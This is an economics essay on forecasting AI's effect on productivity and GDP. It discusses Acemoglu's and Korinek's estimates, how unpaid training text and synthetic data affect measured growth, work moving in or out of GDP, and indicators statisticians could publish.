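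Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.55 percent TFP gain over a decade already looks low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026 and that people used it for a tenth of those. With the savings they assume for that date, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38 percent, about half or more of Acemoglu's forecast. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, so it is only a proxy for AI use in general.

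The extreme scenario is harder to judge. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says it would probably require AI that improves itself. Some economists who reviewed the model considered this scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

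In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but they consider 4 to 5 percent annual growth a more reasonable baseline than double digits for the next 10 to 15 years. Double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, and consumers would have to keep spending on the goods and services that AI makes cheaper. If they spend the savings on things that still need human work or scarce materials, those things will hold back growth. Even 4.7 percent a year would double the economy in 15 years.

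### Misreading past growth

None of these forecasts estimates AI's effect by extrapolating from past TFP growth, so the error that free data causes in past figures hardly affects them. The error matters more to someone who sees a recent rise in productivity and expects it to continue.

Suppose a forecaster assumes that the 2.7 percent productivity growth Brynjolfsson calculated for 2025, as reported by Ma, will last ten years. Her forecast of output per hour at the end of that period will be about 14 percent higher than one based on the previous decade's average growth of 1.4 percent. If the recent rise mostly has earlier causes, as Carollo and colleagues believe, much of that 14 percent is not due to AI.

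Correcting for unpaid inputs would change her forecast far less. An error of 0.02 percentage points a year in national TFP growth, as in the earlier example, adds up to about 0.2 percent over ten years.

Forecasters can overestimate AI's lasting effect on growth if they extrapolate from the current investment boom. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, attributes about a third of current American growth to the technology boom, after subtracting imports. The boom consists of spending on data centres, computers and software, which will stop adding to growth once it levels off, whether or not the equipment makes anyone more productive.

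### What a free input does to cost savings

Free text affects one number in Acemoglu's formula, the cost saving. Suppose a firm pays $100 for a task, or $73 if it uses AI, and $10 of the $73 goes to the AI developer. If the developer had to pay writers and raised its price to $15, the saving would fall from 27 to 22 percent. The formula would then give a TFP gain of 0.54 instead of 0.66 percent. The gain would be smaller still if the higher price led firms to use AI for fewer tasks.

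Paying for old text would not use any more of the economy's resources, because the writers finished their work years ago. The payment would only move income from developers and their customers to the writers. A forecast based on the free price therefore better estimates the real saving from existing text.

Unlike existing text, new text still takes someone time to write. If models need new answers every year, a forecast that treats those answers as free overstates the saving, even if the volunteers who write them are unpaid. Hulten's theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which prices reflect what each input contributes, and a useful input with a price of zero doesn't fit that assumption.

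### How much human text is left?

The extreme scenario also depends on AI improving. Korinek and colleagues assume that the saving on each task grows from about 36 percent in mid-2026 to 55 percent in 2030. Their model contains labour and one kind of capital, but no data, so it cannot show whether developers will have enough text to achieve this. If the saving stayed at 36 percent and the other assumptions held, the formula's TFP gain in 2030 would be about 8 percent instead of 14 percent.

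In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments, with an uncertainty range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for differences in quality and for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if datasets kept growing at the same pace.

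Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. If a developer started with that much text and enlarged its dataset 2.8-fold a year, the growth rate underlying Nakamura and colleagues' price index, it would reach 300 trillion tokens in about two years. Developers could still train every later model on the same text and would lose only the yearly growth in free text.

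Developers can use models to write more training text, and Qwen3 was already trained partly on such synthetic data. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when they trained each new model on the previous model's output, later models lost rare material and eventually produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this decline did not happen when they kept the original human text and added synthetic text to it. Synthetic data can therefore add to the stock of human text but is a poor replacement for it.

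Training by trial and automatic checking needs even less new writing. A model attempts a mathematical problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that this method raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, without human-written solutions in that stage of training. The model had already learned from human text in pretraining.

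Automatic checking works best for proofs, programs and other work with a clear test of success. It is harder to check automatically whether a eulogy is moving, so developers still need people to judge such work. Acemoglu's July essay calls for markets in high-quality data from experts, which would turn some of this contribution into a paid input.

### When free text stops growing

Suppose an AI industry has sales of $100 million. It spends $40 million on capital and $40 million on staff, and the remaining $20 million is profit from using free text. As in the earlier growth accounts, a 1 percent increase in text raises output by 0.2 percent. In a normal year, text grows by 20 percent, capital by 8 percent and staff by 2 percent, and output grows by 10 percent.

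The table shows the next year if free text keeps growing, and three possible outcomes if it stops. Prices and pay stay the same.

| What happens to text | Sales | Costs | Profit | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text keeps growing | $110m | $84m | $26m | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Growth stops, with no replacement | $106m | $84m | $22m | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Substitutes replace the growth | $110m | $86m | $24m | 1.6% | 4.0% |
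| Developers pay for all text | $110m | $108m | $2m | 2.0% | 2.0% |

When substitutes replace growth in human text, developers need more chips and engineers to produce synthetic data and run automatic checks. The example assumes capital then grows by 12 percent and staff by 3 percent. Sales grow as fast as before, but costs are $2 million higher and measured TFP growth drops from 4.4 to 1.6 percent. True TFP growth doubles, because learning to improve models without more human text is technical progress. A forecaster who looked only at the measured figures would conclude that progress had slowed.

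When developers pay for text, they buy 20 percent more of it than they used before, at a total cost of $24 million. This takes most of their profit, but they produce as much as they would have with free text. Measured TFP growth is now correct if statisticians count the text as an input. If developers had to pay only for the additional text, they would spend $4 million and keep $22 million in profit.

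Because the AI industry is so small, any effect on a national forecast would come mainly from the firms that use AI, if they saved less because AI improved more slowly or its price rose.

### Work that moves in or out of GDP

Even a perfect GDP forecast could predict AI's benefits poorly. Suppose a household pays a tax preparer $200 a year, then switches to a free chatbot and spends an hour doing its own return. The work moves outside the production boundary, and consumer spending falls by $200.

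If the household saves the $200 and the preparer finds no other work, GDP falls by $200. If the household spends the $200 at a restaurant, GDP stays the same, even though the household now has a dinner as well as a tax return. An account of household production might add $15 for the hour. In principle, statisticians could treat the switch as a fall in the price of tax advice, but they would first have to decide that the chatbot's advice was as good as the preparer's.

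Little of what households do with AI shows up in their spending. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Korinek and colleagues leave household use out of their scenarios because GDP largely excludes it.

Work can also move from unpaid to paid, the reverse of Pigou's housekeeper example. Suppose a programmer spends 200 hours a year answering questions on a public forum, until an AI developer hires her to spend those hours writing similar answers for $20 an hour. If the answers become part of a lasting data asset, GDP rises by $4,000, even though she does the same work and the forum's readers may be worse off because they no longer see it.

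So far these shifts are too small to affect national growth. If ten million households each stopped paying $200 for a tax preparer and saved the money, GDP would fall by $2 billion, or less than 0.01 percent. Mercor's revenue from finding experts to write training material was even smaller.

### Output-saving technical change

The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura have a name for what happened to the household with the chatbot. They call it output-saving technical change, which means that people need fewer purchased goods and services to be equally well off. In a simple version of their idea,

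growth in well-being = growth in goods and services bought + growth in how much people get out of them

If a household used to spend $50,000 a year and can now live just as well on $49,800, the last term has grown by about 0.4 percent. GDP includes only the purchases.

Ordinary technical progress saves inputs. Coyle and Poquiz mention that the airline Qantas used AI to plan its routes and saved a good deal of fuel. It provides the same flights with less fuel, so measured TFP rises. But when a household stops buying tax advice, the economy produces less and uses less labour, so measured TFP may not change.

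Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to cause more such cases, for example when a chatbot accurately tells a patient whether she needs a doctor. Recorded output could then fall even if patients are just as healthy. They add that total output may eventually rise as the economy adjusts. The doctor has time for another patient, and the tax preparer may find another job. Output-saving change is therefore most likely to mislead a forecaster who looks only a few years ahead, before people find other uses for the time and money they save.

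### How large would the missing value have to be?

In 2017, the economist Chad Syverson tested a similar claim about the internet, that statisticians were missing the value of free digital services. Some economists suspected that this explained why American productivity growth had fallen from about 2.8 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3 percent over the next 11 years.

Syverson calculated that without the slowdown, the economy would have been about $3 trillion larger in 2015. Even the largest estimate of what people gained from the internet was less than a third of that. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that used or produced more digital technology. Unmeasured digital output could therefore explain at most part of the slowdown.

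The same test applies to AI forecasts. Anthropic puts American GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $36.3 trillion in the substantial one. If official figures matched the modest scenario, the substantial one could be true only if statisticians had missed $2.2 trillion of output.

The table compares this gap with estimates from other parts of the debate, assuming that unpaid text earned a fifth of the $250 billion in American AI GDP. The barter figure includes only the increase in growth after 2022 that Nakamura and colleagues think AI probably caused.

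| Possible missing value | Size | Share of the $2.2 trillion gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trillion words at Reddit's price | $4 billion | 0.2% |
| Return on unpaid text | $50 billion | 2% |
| Nvidia's unrecorded exports, past year | $90 billion | 4% |
| Free AI services, valued as barter | $120 billion | 5% |
| Consumer surplus from generative AI | $183 billion | 8% |
| All American user-generated content | $407 billion | 19% |

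These figures overlap and measure different things, so they shouldn't be added together. Consumer surplus isn't output, and most user-generated content has little to do with AI. Even if they were added, the total would be only about two-fifths of the gap, so mismeasurement is currently too small to make a substantial change look modest.

This could change if AI keeps growing. A fifth of AI GDP would equal $2.2 trillion if AI GDP reached $11 trillion, 44 times its 2025 level. At the growth rate of 2024 and 2025, about 145 percent a year, that would take a little over four years. But the AI industry would then make up about a quarter to a third of the economy, and it would be obvious that AI had transformed the economy even without a correction for unpaid text.

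Mismeasurement matters more for low forecasts. Acemoglu's forecast of 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP is roughly $310 billion to $465 billion in today's economy. The $183 billion of consumer surplus is about half as large, although some of it reflects use at work and is already in GDP. Someone who accepts his forecast could reasonably say that AI's benefits will be considerably larger than its effect on GDP.

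### Indicators to publish beside GDP

To tell whether AI is behind a rise in productivity, economists need to know how much firms use it, but American surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses AI at all. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* notes that the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey is timely, but only about 10 to 15 percent of firms respond. A newer annual survey was due to ask firms how much they spent on AI in 2025. Its results are slow to appear, and by mid-2026 only those for 2023 were available.

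Asking firms what AI has done for them will also become less useful. Goldschlag points out that the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is for managers to separate its effects from those of other changes. Coyle and Poquiz therefore suggest asking workers which tasks they do, how long these take and which technologies they use. Their answers would help replace the assumptions in Acemoglu's formula with measurements.

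Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* that statistical agencies should start building extended accounts for AI before the lack of figures harms policy. Coyle and Poquiz consider electricity use a useful indicator of AI activity. It is easy to measure, but it will understate growth if chips and models become more efficient.

No agency tracks how much new human text developers use. Useful figures would include the number of new public answers and articles each year, the share of training text that is synthetic, and the amount developers pay for writing and feedback. If payments rose but the amount of writing did not, that would suggest that previously unpaid work was being paid for and counted in GDP. It would suggest that developers had found effective substitutes for human text if models kept improving while both human text and payments fell.

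For households, Coyle and Poquiz recommend measuring how long it takes people to get something done. In the tax example, GDP would show only the lost $200. A survey could also record that the household filed its return, how long that took and whether the tax office found any mistakes.
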